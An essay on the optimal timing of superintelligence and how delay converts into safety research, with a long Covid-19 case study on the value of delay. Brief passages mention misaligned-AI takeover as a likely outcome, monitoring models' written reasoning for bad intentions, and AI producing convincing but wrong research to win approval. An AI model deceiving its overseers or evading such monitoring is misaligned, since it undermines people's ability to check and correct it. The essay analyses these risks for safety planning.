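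In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader of his paper turned this equivalence into an objection. The model would then favour killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find horrifying. The reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble, a 97 percent risk of killing everyone, is worse, because the surviving 3 percent could at least have children and rebuild. Waiting for safety research lowers the percentage but doesn't remove the problem. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, Bostrom's best launch date still carries a 32 percent risk of killing everyone.

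Bostrom answered that 97 percent is the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant to call such a risk acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same. A lottery would also leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives, which some people object to even when everyone started with the same chance. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they do much less to make the gamble acceptable, because the model leaves out both the rule against killing and the value of human survival.

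Haggstrom expects readers to take Bostrom's paper as advice to hurry. He accuses Bostrom of preparing an easy reply to critics, which is that he was only working out what one moral view implies. A defender might argue that people would want to gamble on a longer life if they thought clearly about their own interests. Haggstrom calls that paternalism, and refuses to accept it when the gamble has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone.

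In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to a similar charge by saying that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. It may be one part of a fuller ethic, or one group of voters in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has some seats. He thinks it useful to examine one part at a time because ethics is complicated. He writes in the preface that he had also planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

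Philosophers normally study one moral view at a time, and Bostrom had already written a separate paper on the impersonal view. But the two analyses still have to be combined to get the parliament's result, and even a few seats for the impersonal view could change it, because so many future lives are at stake in an extinction. His calculation therefore doesn't fully support his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which recommends building the technology quickly and pausing before full use.

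### Would an AI civilisation count?

One critic of the impersonal case for delay, writing for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), argues that it is less utilitarian than it looks. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave no civilisation, whereas AI systems that did so might go on to settle the galaxy. A utilitarian who counts every conscious being equally can't assume that the AI systems' lives would be worth less than ours. On this account, many people who cite the astronomical stakes are expressing a preference for the human species.

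If so, the critic continues, the remaining reason to fear extinction is what it would do to people now alive, and they also lose by waiting. Suppose a ten-year pause cuts the risk of extinction from 2 percent to 1. Each person's chance of being killed by AI falls by one percentage point, but about 680 million people, more than 8 percent of the world's population, die during the pause. One opponent agreed that a pause that lowered the risk by less than about one percentage point a year would not be worthwhile to someone who gave future lives no weight. But the same opponent expected a real pause to lower the risk by notably more than that.

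Other replies were that the AI systems might not be conscious, and that nobody has shown that a world they ran would contain as much of value as a human one. Another was that people share many of their values with their children, who grow up in the same culture, but have much less reason to expect an AI that had killed everyone to share them. The critic answered that we know too little to say which civilisation would be better, and should suspend judgement.

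Being unsure whether an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one does not remove the case for delay. If it had 99 percent of the expected value of a human civilisation, then by the arithmetic in *Astronomical Waste*, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would still be worth 100,000 years of delay. The objection works only if the AI civilisation would be at least as good in expectation. A strict utilitarian might believe that, but most people who want a delay are not strict utilitarians and can count human survival as one of the things that matter.

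### Where the two views agree

A delay that does nothing to reduce the danger from AI has little value on either view. It harms living people more than it helps them unless catastrophe is very likely, and for someone who counts future people, it only adds background hazard. A delay that rapidly lowers the danger is worthwhile on both views.

People who count only the living and people who also count future generations disagree about delays that reduce the risk only slightly. If the launch risk is 10 percent today, a one-year delay has to lower it by about 0.6 percentage points to benefit people now alive, given the actual death rate, or by 2.2 points given Bostrom's higher rate. On the impersonal view, which includes future generations, a reduction of about 0.1 points would be enough if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. A year of research that cut the risk to 7 percent would therefore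 be worth the delay on either view. If it cut the risk only to 9.7 percent, the delay would be worthwhile only if future generations count.

Better medicine during the wait would narrow this disagreement. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, developed without superintelligence, that is sure to arrive within five years and would reduce age-related decline by 90 percent. Waiting 50 years might then make sense even to someone who cared only about people alive today, since most of those people could expect to live to see the launch. A pause that lets doctors use existing AI and researchers develop specialised medical tools therefore does less harm than one that stops everything.

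Both views also support spending far more on safety. The American government values a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Jones (2025) starts from this valuation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and calculates that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk would be justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations counted for nothing. Counting them would justify spending more. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and the spending does little to reduce it.

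## How research turns time into safety

The calculations of the best launch date assumed that safety research removes the same share of the remaining risk each year. In the worked example, waiting lowers the risk by almost 32 percentage points in the first decade, about 12 in the second and about 4 in the third, so even a short delay provides a good part of the benefit.

Researchers would find the same fraction of the remaining flaws each year if the danger came from a great many separate flaws, all equally hard to find, and the same number of people kept looking. But they will probably find the easy flaws first and then slow down. The danger might also come from one deep problem, and years of work on it could fail to reduce the risk at all. A two-year delay might be worth half as much as a ten-year delay or almost nothing, depending on which of these possibilities is closest to the truth.

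### A problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows whether making superintelligence safe would take a hundred researcher-years or a hundred thousand. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to reason about problems of unknown difficulty, such as economical fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture. He assumes that each problem takes a fixed amount of work, D, to solve, and that anything less achieves nothing. People who can't guess D even to the nearest factor of ten can treat each doubling of effort, within some plausible range, as equally likely to contain it.

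If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time people have done z researcher-years of work is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

With a range from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether it goes from 10 to 20 or from 5,000 to 10,000. The first 1,000 researcher-years give a 75 percent chance of success, but going from 5,000 to 6,000 adds only about 2 points.

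Those 2 points are the gain people would estimate before starting. If they have already done 5,000 researcher-years and failed, they know that D is above 5,000. By assumption it is also below 10,000, so the next 1,000 researcher-years have a 26 percent chance of succeeding. That chance is high mostly because of the upper limit. If the problem might take up to a million researcher-years, the same 1,000 have a chance of about 3 percent. Cotton-Barratt also considers a model with no upper limit, and there too the chance that one more researcher-year brings success is inversely proportional to the work already done.

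For a field of constant size, each further year of delay is therefore worth less than the one before. Suppose a field of 500 researchers has spent 1,000 researcher-years on a problem without solving it, and the solution takes at most 10,000 in total. The chance of solving it is 18 percent in the next year, 12 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. If the field grew fast enough to double its total work every year, these gains would not shrink.

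The history of mathematics gives this model some support. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew roughly exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. But it is much harder to tell when an AI system has been made safe than when a conjecture has been proved.

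If the danger comes from many separate problems, the returns can look logarithmic in hindsight as well as in advance. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt imagines 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, with researchers dividing their time evenly among those still unsolved. They solve 58 problems in the first 1,000 units of work, including 16 in the first 200, but only 23 more in the next 1,000. He warns that the pattern may fail near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the others. Both warnings apply to AI safety, which is a young field where many people suspect that one or two problems matter more than the rest.

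### Work that more people cannot speed up

These models treat 1,000 people working for a year as equivalent to ten people working for a century. Nate Soares thinks the difference matters a great deal for AI alignment. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that take 25 years each, because each step depends on the one before. The project therefore takes at least 25 years, however many people join. If the AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so somehow completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

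In this example, delaying the AI from 24 years away to 26 makes success possible, but delaying it from 10 years to 12 gains nothing. This kind of threshold can mislead anyone who decides one year at a time. Suppose that five more years of sequential work would raise the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 90 percent, with no improvement until the end, and that the background hazard is 2.5 percent a year. Waiting the full five years gives a 79 percent chance of a good launch, but waiting only four gives 45 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent chance from launching at once. The waiting rule derived earlier compares the gain and loss from a little more delay, so following it here would wrongly lead to an immediate launch.

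Nobody knows how long the remaining research will take, so each year of delay can add to the chance of finishing it, instead of all the benefit depending on whether the delay reaches a known completion date. If the research is equally likely to take any time up to 25 years, each year of delay adds 4 percentage points to that chance, and the twentieth year is worth as much as the first.

Soares draws his evidence from the history of mathematics and physics. He thinks it would have been hard to reach anything like general relativity without one person spending years rethinking the basic concepts, and that fields often need a new generation, trained on a flawed framework, to find a better one. He accepts that many people can study the behavior of existing AI systems in parallel. One reader objected that his examples were all theoretical, and that engineers have often worked faster in large numbers,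 as they did in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem because nobody knows, even in principle, what the solution would involve, but that many engineers could help once somebody did.

A third reader doubted that safety needs a complete theory. Rough methods might be good enough to align the next generation of AI, which could then help align the generation after it. If that works, keeping the methods ahead of the systems matters more than completing the long sequence of theoretical steps. Success with today's models is some evidence for this view, but it can't show that the same methods will work on a model that understands the tests better than its testers do.

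### Several problems at once

Wei Dai thinks that AI could go badly wrong even if it never seizes power. People might mistreat conscious AI systems, a few people might use AI to gain permanent control over everyone else, or AI systems might become so persuasive that human judgement stops being reliable. He suspects that some of these problems will take decades of philosophical work to solve, and that a pause would therefore need to last decades.

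In an online exchange with the philosopher William MacAskill, he gave an example of how having several such problems changes the value of a pause. Suppose the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10).

The chance of solving one problem, f(x), starts at 50 percent, and the chance of failure halves every ten years. If a good future requires solving four such independent problems, the chance of solving them all is f(x)⁴. The next table also shows the result for ten problems.

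| Length of pause | One problem | Four problems | Ten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% | 6% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% | 26% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% | 52% |

With one problem, successive decades add 25, 12.5 and about 6 points. With four problems, they add about 25, 27 and 19. The second decade adds slightly more than the first because early progress on one problem does little good while the other three remain likely to fail. The effect is mild with four problems, where the first year adds 1.9 points and the eleventh, one of the most valuable years, adds 2.9. It is much stronger with ten problems, where the third decade adds nearly five times as much as the first.

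The best wait before launch is also longer when there are more problems. With a background hazard of 2.5 percent a year, it is about 9 years for one problem and about 26 years for four.

MacAskill expected the opposite pattern for a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software. He argued that the value of lengthening this period grows no faster than the logarithm of its length. Going from six months to a year would then be worth at least as much as going from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. He added that even a short pause keeps people from being taken by surprise. In Dai's example with four problems, by contrast, the second six months add about 1 point and the second ten years add 27.

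One of MacAskill's reasons is that research can achieve only so much, since nobody can improve on a complete solution. That limit means the gains must eventually shrink, but they can grow first, as Dai's example shows. A better reply to Dai is that the problems may not be all-or-nothing. If solving each of four problems secured a quarter of the future's value regardless of the others, the four together would have the same diminishing returns as one. MacAskill did ask Dai why he spoke of reducing the risks to an acceptable level instead of counting how much good each effort would do on average. Solving AI welfare seems valuable even if power is badly concentrated, but it would be worth nothing if everyone died. So Dai's example fits best when failing at any one problem would ruin everything.

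Dai gave two other reasons why later years might be worth more. People with artificially enhanced intelligence might grow up during a long pause and speed up the work. Humanity might also reach the point of understanding the situation well enough to make good decisions about AI, and the last bit of progress needed to get there would be extremely valuable. Both reasons are speculative, and the first requires a pause long enough for children to become researchers, unless scientists find a way to enhance adults.

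Even people who accept logarithmic returns can disagree about their size. In Cotton-Barratt's model, each doubling was worth 7.5 percentage points when the problem could take from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years. A reader of Soares's essay guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly what powerful AI will look like and building strong superintelligence would be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. Another reader expected no such period, because people would build superintelligence before they understood how it worked.

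### Total effort and the price of safety

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development for many years. One author argues that length is the wrong measure of a slowdown, because five well-used years could reduce the danger more than ten badly used ones.

On this account, the total amount of relevant safety work matters more. It depends on how many researchers there are, human or artificial, how productive they are and how long they have. A pause that froze AI at a low level would give researchers years but little AI labour, and they might spend those years studying systems unlike the dangerous ones. The author thinks alignment might require hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed, more than any pause could provide without help from AI.

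A delay also lets developers give up more efficiency for safety. Many of today's models write out their reasoning in words, so people and monitoring programs can check it for signs of bad intentions. Models that reasoned in long strings of numbers might be more efficient, but nobody could easily read their reasoning. A company in a close race may feel it has to adopt the more efficient method. Under an agreement that everyone can verify, all the companies could give up that method and use more computing power to reach the same capability. This would reduce the risk without any new discovery, so a measure of research progress alone would miss it.

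The same author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years, 50 percent if they impose harsh compute limits for ten years with no exemption for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. By his estimates, having the ten years adds 30 points, and using them well adds another 45. These numbers are one person's opinion of his own group's plan, and the 95 percent assumes that the plan works as intended. But his reason for rating the harsh limits lower makes sense, because safety researchers also need computing power and a cap with no exemption slows their work too.

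Plan A still needs a lot of calendar time. In a discussion headed *AI 2040 Plan A*, a co-author of the plan said it gives many people access to roughly human-level AI for many years, in the hope that they will make progress on the philosophical problems. He conceded that making AI systems good at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough plan for a world with much less time, by Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In this case, which they call Plan C, a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and is willing to spend most of that lead on safety. They judge that a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows their advice, and they expect real companies to act much less sensibly.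 This is the judgement of two people who think about these plans for a living, in notes they describe as a very rough draft, but they evidently doubt that a few months would be enough, even with a great deal of help from AI.

### When AI systems do the research

AI research assistants could increase how much safety research each month of delay allows. In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez guessed that a year of alignment research with such assistants might be worth 5 to 10 times as much as a year at the time. At that rate, six weeks of delay would supply as much research as 30 to 60 weeks without them. Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, gives the help from AI assistants as a reason to prefer an international pause in two years over one now, though he calls his view very tentative.

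Speeding up most of a project's tasks tenfold speeds up the whole project by less than that. Suppose people must do a fifth of the work themselves, such as checking results and deciding what to trust, and AI does the rest ten times as fast as they could. The project then goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could speed it up only fivefold. For a tenfold speed-up overall, people would have to hand over more than nine-tenths of the work.

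Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck. They think that past a certain level, smarter AI systems would not get more safety research done, because developers would have to hold the systems back until people understood the results well enough to trust them. Developers could avoid that limit by trusting the systems to check one another, but they would first need good evidence that the systems were trustworthy, and finding that evidence is a large part of the research.

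There is also a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams who write the same paper have produced only one paper's worth of knowledge. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements several times over. AI researchers face the same difficulty, because some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work.

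Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement. Copies of an AI system can share code and notes immediately, and they don't need years of education. But at present they tend to make the same mistakes. He remarks that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. This could matter even more in safety research, because the copies might all miss the very flaw they need to find.

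Trammell's argument is about research in general, so it also applies to work on AI capabilities. If capability research also ran into these limits, developers would take longer to reach dangerous systems, and safety researchers would have more time even without a pause. The situation would be worse if AI systems could divide up capability research more easily than safety research. Adding millions of AI researchers to both fields would then put safety research further behind, and a pause in capability work would be especially useful because it would let safety research catch up.

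Dai worries that AI systems could produce convincing research that is wrong. People can judge progress on some of these problems only by their own opinion, and a system trained to win their approval may mislead them more easily than it makes real progress. Apparent solutions would then multiply quickly without reducing the risk. But Dai also thinks AI could speed up philosophy and strategy much more than experimental science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results. If so, some of the work that Soares expects to take a generation might go quickly, provided somebody could tell whether it was right.

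### Taking people off research to win time

Larsen and colleagues made the guess about AI assistants in an essay urging many alignment researchers to stop doing alignment research. They estimated that about 20 percent of alignment researchers were working to "buy time", and recommended raising that to 40 to 60 percent. Such work includes explaining the dangers to people at AI companies, arranging agreements between companies and designing tests that would lead a company to hold back a dangerous model.

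Their main argument was that a delay gives everyone in the field more time to work. In a field of 300 equally productive people, one person contributes a three-hundredth of a year's research. If that person instead spends the year delaying the dangerous system by a little over a day, the other 299 together do about as much extra work. The added days also come at the end, when there are more researchers, with better tools and more knowledge of the systems they are trying to make safe.

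Work on delay leaves fewer people doing research. Take a field of 100 equally productive researchers with ten years left. If 30 of them leave to work on delay, they must postpone the outcome by more than four years to make up for the lost research. But Larsen and colleagues believed that the best researchers might be worth 50 to 100 times as much as a typical one. If two of the 100 are each worth 50 of the others and stay in research, the 30 who leave need to postpone the outcome by only about 1.8 years. Their argument therefore depended on identifying the best researchers, which they thought was often possible after 6 to 12 months.

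One sceptic guessed that about 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, and doubted that a few hundred could hold back so many. A defender replied that only about 3,000 people might be working at the frontier. By either count, gaining even a day of delay per person per year is much harder than it looks from the arithmetic, because the people who would have to slow down have strong reasons to resist. A good safety technique that is easy to adopt might meet no resistance. Larsen thought the strongest objection was that slowing the more careful companies might let a less careful one build powerful AI first.

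Anthropic's reassignment of staff in 2026 avoids part of this drawback because it moves people from building models to safety work. One hundred people working for six weeks supply about 11.5 researcher-years. In the example of a problem that takes up to 10,000 researcher-years, that much work would have about a 1.4 percent chance of solving the problem if the field had already done 200 researcher-years without success, but only about a 0.3 percent chance if it had done 4,000. The reassignment could do more good if the new people relieved a bottleneck, such as a shortage of engineers to run experiments, or stayed after the six weeks.

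### How little anyone has measured

These models require an estimate of how much the danger falls for each unit of work, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 provides little basis for one. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This suggests that AI could also help with the parts of safety research that have clear tests, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could help with problems whose solutions people cannot easily check. Faster improvement also leaves safety researchers less time before each new level of capability.

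Trammell writes that hardly anyone has studied how far AI research can run in parallel, and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed time. They could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeated one another's work, and how much the agents gained from better coordination tools.

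Safety researchers could run a similar experiment by planting faults in a model and counting how many each group of agents found. Varying the time as well as the number of agents would show whether ten agents working for a month find more faults than a hundred working for three days. The results would cover only the kinds of fault that researchers had thought to plant, but even a rough answer would help a company with six weeks to spare decide whether to look for more researchers or more time.

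Some of the effort that a delay makes possible will not go into safety. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to increase capabilities too quickly, which leaves safety staff less time with each system. Soares criticizes researchers who justify capability work by saying that it helps alignment even more. In his view, they usually speed up alignment work that many people could have done in parallel anyway, and take away years needed for work that must be done in sequence. Agreements to share research can weaken the incentive to do it, because a company that pays for a safety technique gives it to its rivals as well. To counter this, Plan A proposes large public subsidies for alignment research, or letting a company that invents a safety technique deploy more capable models for a time.

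## Covid-19: time bought, used and wasted

Nobody has measured how quickly research makes AI safer, but during the Covid-19 pandemic researchers could count infections, vaccinations and deaths, so they could often tell whether a delay had saved lives. A lockdown or a closed border delays infections without making the virus less deadly. If a vaccine or a better treatment has reached people by the time they catch it, fewer die. If nothing has changed, about as many die as would have died without the delay. Slowing an epidemic can also save lives without any new medicine, because hospitals treat patients better when fewer arrive at once.

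### A few days, and a lost month

On 23 January 2020, Chinese authorities stopped travel out of Wuhan, where the outbreak began. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) estimated how much time this gained in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*. They divided the world into more than 3,200 areas around airports and other transport hubs, and simulated people catching the virus, passing it on and travelling between areas. They adjusted the model until it matched the cases other countries had found in travellers from China. In the fitted model, infections doubled about every 4.2 days.

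The travel ban delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, because infected people had already carried the virus to other cities. The effect abroad was larger at first, with 77 percent fewer cases arriving from mainland China in early February than would have without the ban. Within two or three weeks the number was rising again, as travellers brought the virus from Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen instead.

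Such a large cut gains so little time because outbreaks grow exponentially. If nine-tenths of the infected travellers stay at home, the outbreak at their destination starts at a tenth of the size and makes up the difference in 3.3 doublings, or two weeks at 4.2 days each. The delay is shorter still if other infected travellers have already arrived. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* estimates that reduced travel in China prevented about 226 exported cases in eleven days, 70 percent of the expected number, but delayed a major epidemic in Japan by only about two days. More distant regions gained more time. A review, *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, cites a model in which the virus reached South America nine days later and Africa eleven days later.

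Travel limits worked much better when combined with other measures. In simulations by Chinazzi and colleagues, even a 90 percent cut in travel to and from mainland China delayed the epidemic there by no more than two weeks if people kept infecting one another at the same rate. If isolation and more careful behaviour also reduced transmission by a quarter, the peak moved from about the start of May to late June.

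Most governments did little with the first weeks. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, when 18 countries outside China had 98 cases between them. By 11 March the world had 118,000 cases in 114 countries. *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reviewed the policies of 28 countries and called February "a lost month". According to the report, governments failed to act because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while they were unsure how serious the virus was.

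The panel had the benefit of hindsight, but a minority of governments acted in time on the same information, a handful of them before they had found a case. An outbreak that doubles every 4.2 days grows about 120-fold in the 29 days of that February. A country that began testing and isolating people on 1 February therefore had a far smaller problem than one that began in March, for which a few extra days from the Wuhan ban made almost no difference.

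### What later patients gained

Doctors had used dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, for decades before the pandemic, but did not know whether it would help people with Covid-19. The RECOVERY trial in British hospitals answered the question within months. According to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*, between 19 March and 8 June 2020 researchers randomly assigned 2,104 patients to receive the drug for up to ten days and 4,321 to receive only the usual care.

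*Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients* reports that the drug lowered the share of patients who died within 28 days from 25.7 to 22.9 percent. Patients on ventilators benefited most. According to *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19*, 29.3 percent of them died with the drug and 41.4 percent without it, a difference of about one death for every eight patients. The drug reduced the risk of death by 18 percent for patients who needed oxygen but no ventilator, and it did not benefit those who needed neither.

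*Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* lists the RECOVERY trial's weaknesses: it had no placebo, and patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug. Six other trials of steroids found no difference in mortality. But death is hard to misjudge, and RECOVERY was large enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

Someone who needed a ventilator in July therefore had a better chance of surviving than a similar patient in March. But the knowledge that made this possible came from people who fell ill in the spring, so part of what a country gained by delaying its epidemic was the chance to learn from countries that had not. If every country had delayed by three months, researchers would have had to wait three months for their patients, and later patients would have gained much less. Vaccine trials also needed places where many people were catching the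 virus.

The first vaccination outside a trial took place on 8 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists made the virus's genome public. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model to reported deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in one year, with a range from 13.7 to 15.9 million. Without vaccines, people might have been more cautious, which would make the true number smaller. The estimate also doesn't separate the effect of vaccines from that of earlier delays. Delay made vaccines more useful, because they could do most for people who had not yet caught the virus, and the countries that had held it back had the most such people left.

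### Valuing distance by the date of a vaccine

Before the vaccines existed, economists had to judge how much distancing was worthwhile without knowing when one would come. A common approach is to treat the vaccine as arriving at random, at a constant rate v per month. If a person would otherwise catch the virus at a rate b per month, the chance that the vaccine comes first is

v / (v + b).

Distancing lowers b. Suppose it raises the average time before infection from six months to twelve, and the person keeps distancing until they are infected or the vaccine arrives. The table shows how much this achieves for different expected waits for the vaccine.

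| Average wait for a vaccine | Chance it comes before infection, no distancing | Chance with distancing | Gain per month of distancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% | 92% | 7.1 points |
| 1 year | 33% | 50% | 2.8 points |
| 10 years | 5% | 9% | 0.4 points |

The total gain is largest for the one-year wait. If a vaccine is a month away, most people would escape infection even without distancing, but they need to distance only briefly, so each month of distancing achieves far more. A full model multiplies these gains by the chance that an infection kills, and weighs them against lost income, schooling and time with others. If no vaccine is expected, the main remaining reasons to slow the epidemic are to protect hospitals and to wait for better treatments.

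The simple version of this calculation assumes that the danger ends when the vaccine arrives. Hong Kong received the vaccine in February 2021, but its worst wave of deaths came a year later.

### Hong Kong and New Zealand in 2022

Hong Kong and New Zealand both kept the virus at very low levels for about two years. Hong Kong, with 7.5 million people, had recorded 213 deaths from Covid-19 by the end of 2021. New Zealand, with 5.1 million, had recorded 44 by the time it stopped trying to eliminate the virus in December 2021. Few people in either place had immunity from an earlier infection when Omicron, a much more contagious variant, spread through both early in 2022.

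Hong Kong could not have held on for longer with the measures it had used. In *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) estimated that each infected person would at first have infected about nine others without controls. Every measure the city had ever used, applied at full strength, would have lowered that number only to about three, and an epidemic grows as long as the number is above one. The same measures would have been enough in the first three waves.

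Hong Kong had vaccinated a much smaller share of its older people than New Zealand had. *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022) reports that on 23 December 2021, 64 percent of eligible people in Hong Kong had received two doses. The share was 63 percent among people in their sixties, 45 percent among those in their seventies, and only 18 percent among those aged 80 or over. In New Zealand, 95 percent of people aged 60 or over had received two doses.

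Between 6 January and 21 March 2022, 5,906 people died of Covid-19 in Hong Kong. Of those who died, 96 percent were 60 or older, and 70 percent of these older people had received no vaccine. Smith and colleagues calculate that unvaccinated people over 60 died at 21 times the rate of those with two or more doses. This is probably too high, because they seem to have used vaccination figures from the end of the wave, when many previously unvaccinated people had just received a dose. With the December figures the ratio is about 6, and the true ratio is likely somewhere in between.

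Countries count Covid-19 deaths differently, so comparing their official figures can mislead. Excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict, avoids this problem. *The shift of percent excess mortality from zero-COVID policy to living-with-COVID policy* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates it for Hong Kong and New Zealand during the first Omicron wave. *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for Hong Kong over the whole of 2022, and *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Senanayake and Lyon, 2024) does the same for New Zealand.

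| | Hong Kong | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 60 or over with two doses | 49% | 95% |
| Covid-19 deaths per million people on the worst day | 38 | 2.1 |
| Average excess mortality in the first Omicron wave | 71% | 9.5% |
| Highest excess mortality in that wave | 103% (one month) | 16.5% (one week) |
| Excess deaths in 2022 per 100,000 people | 184 | about 54 |

Deaths in Hong Kong and New Zealand differ by a factor of 18 on the worst days but only about three over the whole year, partly because New Zealand's deaths were more evenly spread. The annual figure is the better measure of what the two places gained from their delays. Even so, Hong Kong had about 13,500 (27 percent) more deaths than expected in 2022, mostly among people aged 80 or over.

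New Zealand's number is less certain. Plank and colleagues first estimated about 2,300 fewer deaths than expected in 2020, 650 fewer in 2021 and 2,700 more in 2022. A later census showed that the country had fewer old people than they had assumed, which lowered the number of expected deaths. In an addendum, Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025) raised the estimate of excess mortality for 2020 to 2023 from 0.7 to 2.0 percent. Many comparable countries had close to 10 percent.

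### Could something else explain the gap?

Hong Kong has about 7,100 people per square kilometre and New Zealand 19. *The End of the Elimination Strategy* points out that New Zealand's figure exaggerates the difference, since about a third of New Zealanders live in Auckland. Cao and colleagues also mention that families in Hong Kong had gathered for the Lunar New Year, which would have helped the virus spread. They attribute part of the high excess mortality in Singapore and South Korea to the northern winter and multigenerational homes, both of which may also have mattered in Hong Kong.

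Singapore is even more densely populated than Hong Kong, but its excess mortality in early 2022 averaged 24 percent, a third of Hong Kong's. Crowding therefore can't be the main explanation for Hong Kong's deaths, though it may well have made the wave there faster. Yang and colleagues attribute Singapore's lower death rate to its government, which used containment as a temporary measure until it had vaccinated the people most at risk.

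The wave's speed mattered because it overwhelmed the hospitals. The share of cases that ended in death roughly tripled in the peak weeks, according to Xin and colleagues. Antiviral pills reached Hong Kong only in late February and March, when the wave was near its peak. Hong Kong also has a larger share of its old people in care homes than most other places do. *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality* (Chong, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that the virus infected 69 percent of care home residents and killed 8 percent, and that these deaths made up almost half of all Covid-19 deaths in that period.

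Vaccination of older people seems to be the largest single reason New Zealand's death rate was lower than Hong Kong's. It is hard to say how much larger than the other reasons, because vaccination also keeps people out of crowded hospitals and so protects other patients. A milder virus does not explain the difference, since both places faced Omicron. Waiting by itself had not made infection much safer either. According to *Epidemiology of Infections with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 Variant, Hong Kong, January–March 2022*, unvaccinated patients early in the Hong Kong wave died at about the same rate as patients of the same age in earlier waves, although this rests on only about a hundred deaths.

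### The same delay with and without vaccination

Imagine a city with 100,000 people aged 80 or over. An epidemic will infect half of them whenever it comes, and 8 percent of those infected will die if unvaccinated. *Contribution of low population immunity to the severe Omicron BA.2 outbreak* reports a slightly higher figure for Hong Kong's wave, in which 9.2 percent of reported cases in that age group died. If the epidemic comes to the imagined city now, it will kill 4,000 of the 100,000.

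Suppose the city holds the virus off for a year and vaccinates nobody. The epidemic still kills about 4,000 people, although they have had another year of life. Now suppose two doses lower the risk of death by 75 percent. If the city vaccinates 18 percent of its oldest people during the year, as Hong Kong did, the delay prevents 540 deaths. If it vaccinates 95 percent, the delay prevents 2,850. The restrictions and their cost could be the same in both cases.

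Each percentage point of coverage prevents 30 deaths, so the value of another month depends on the pace of vaccination. Hong Kong took ten months to give two doses to 18 percent of its oldest residents, or 1.8 points a month. At that pace, an extra month of delay prevents about 54 deaths in the imaginary city. Between late December 2021 and late March 2022, as Omicron spread, coverage in this age group rose from 18 to 39 percent, or about 7 points a month, which raises the number of deaths prevented by an extra month to about 210.

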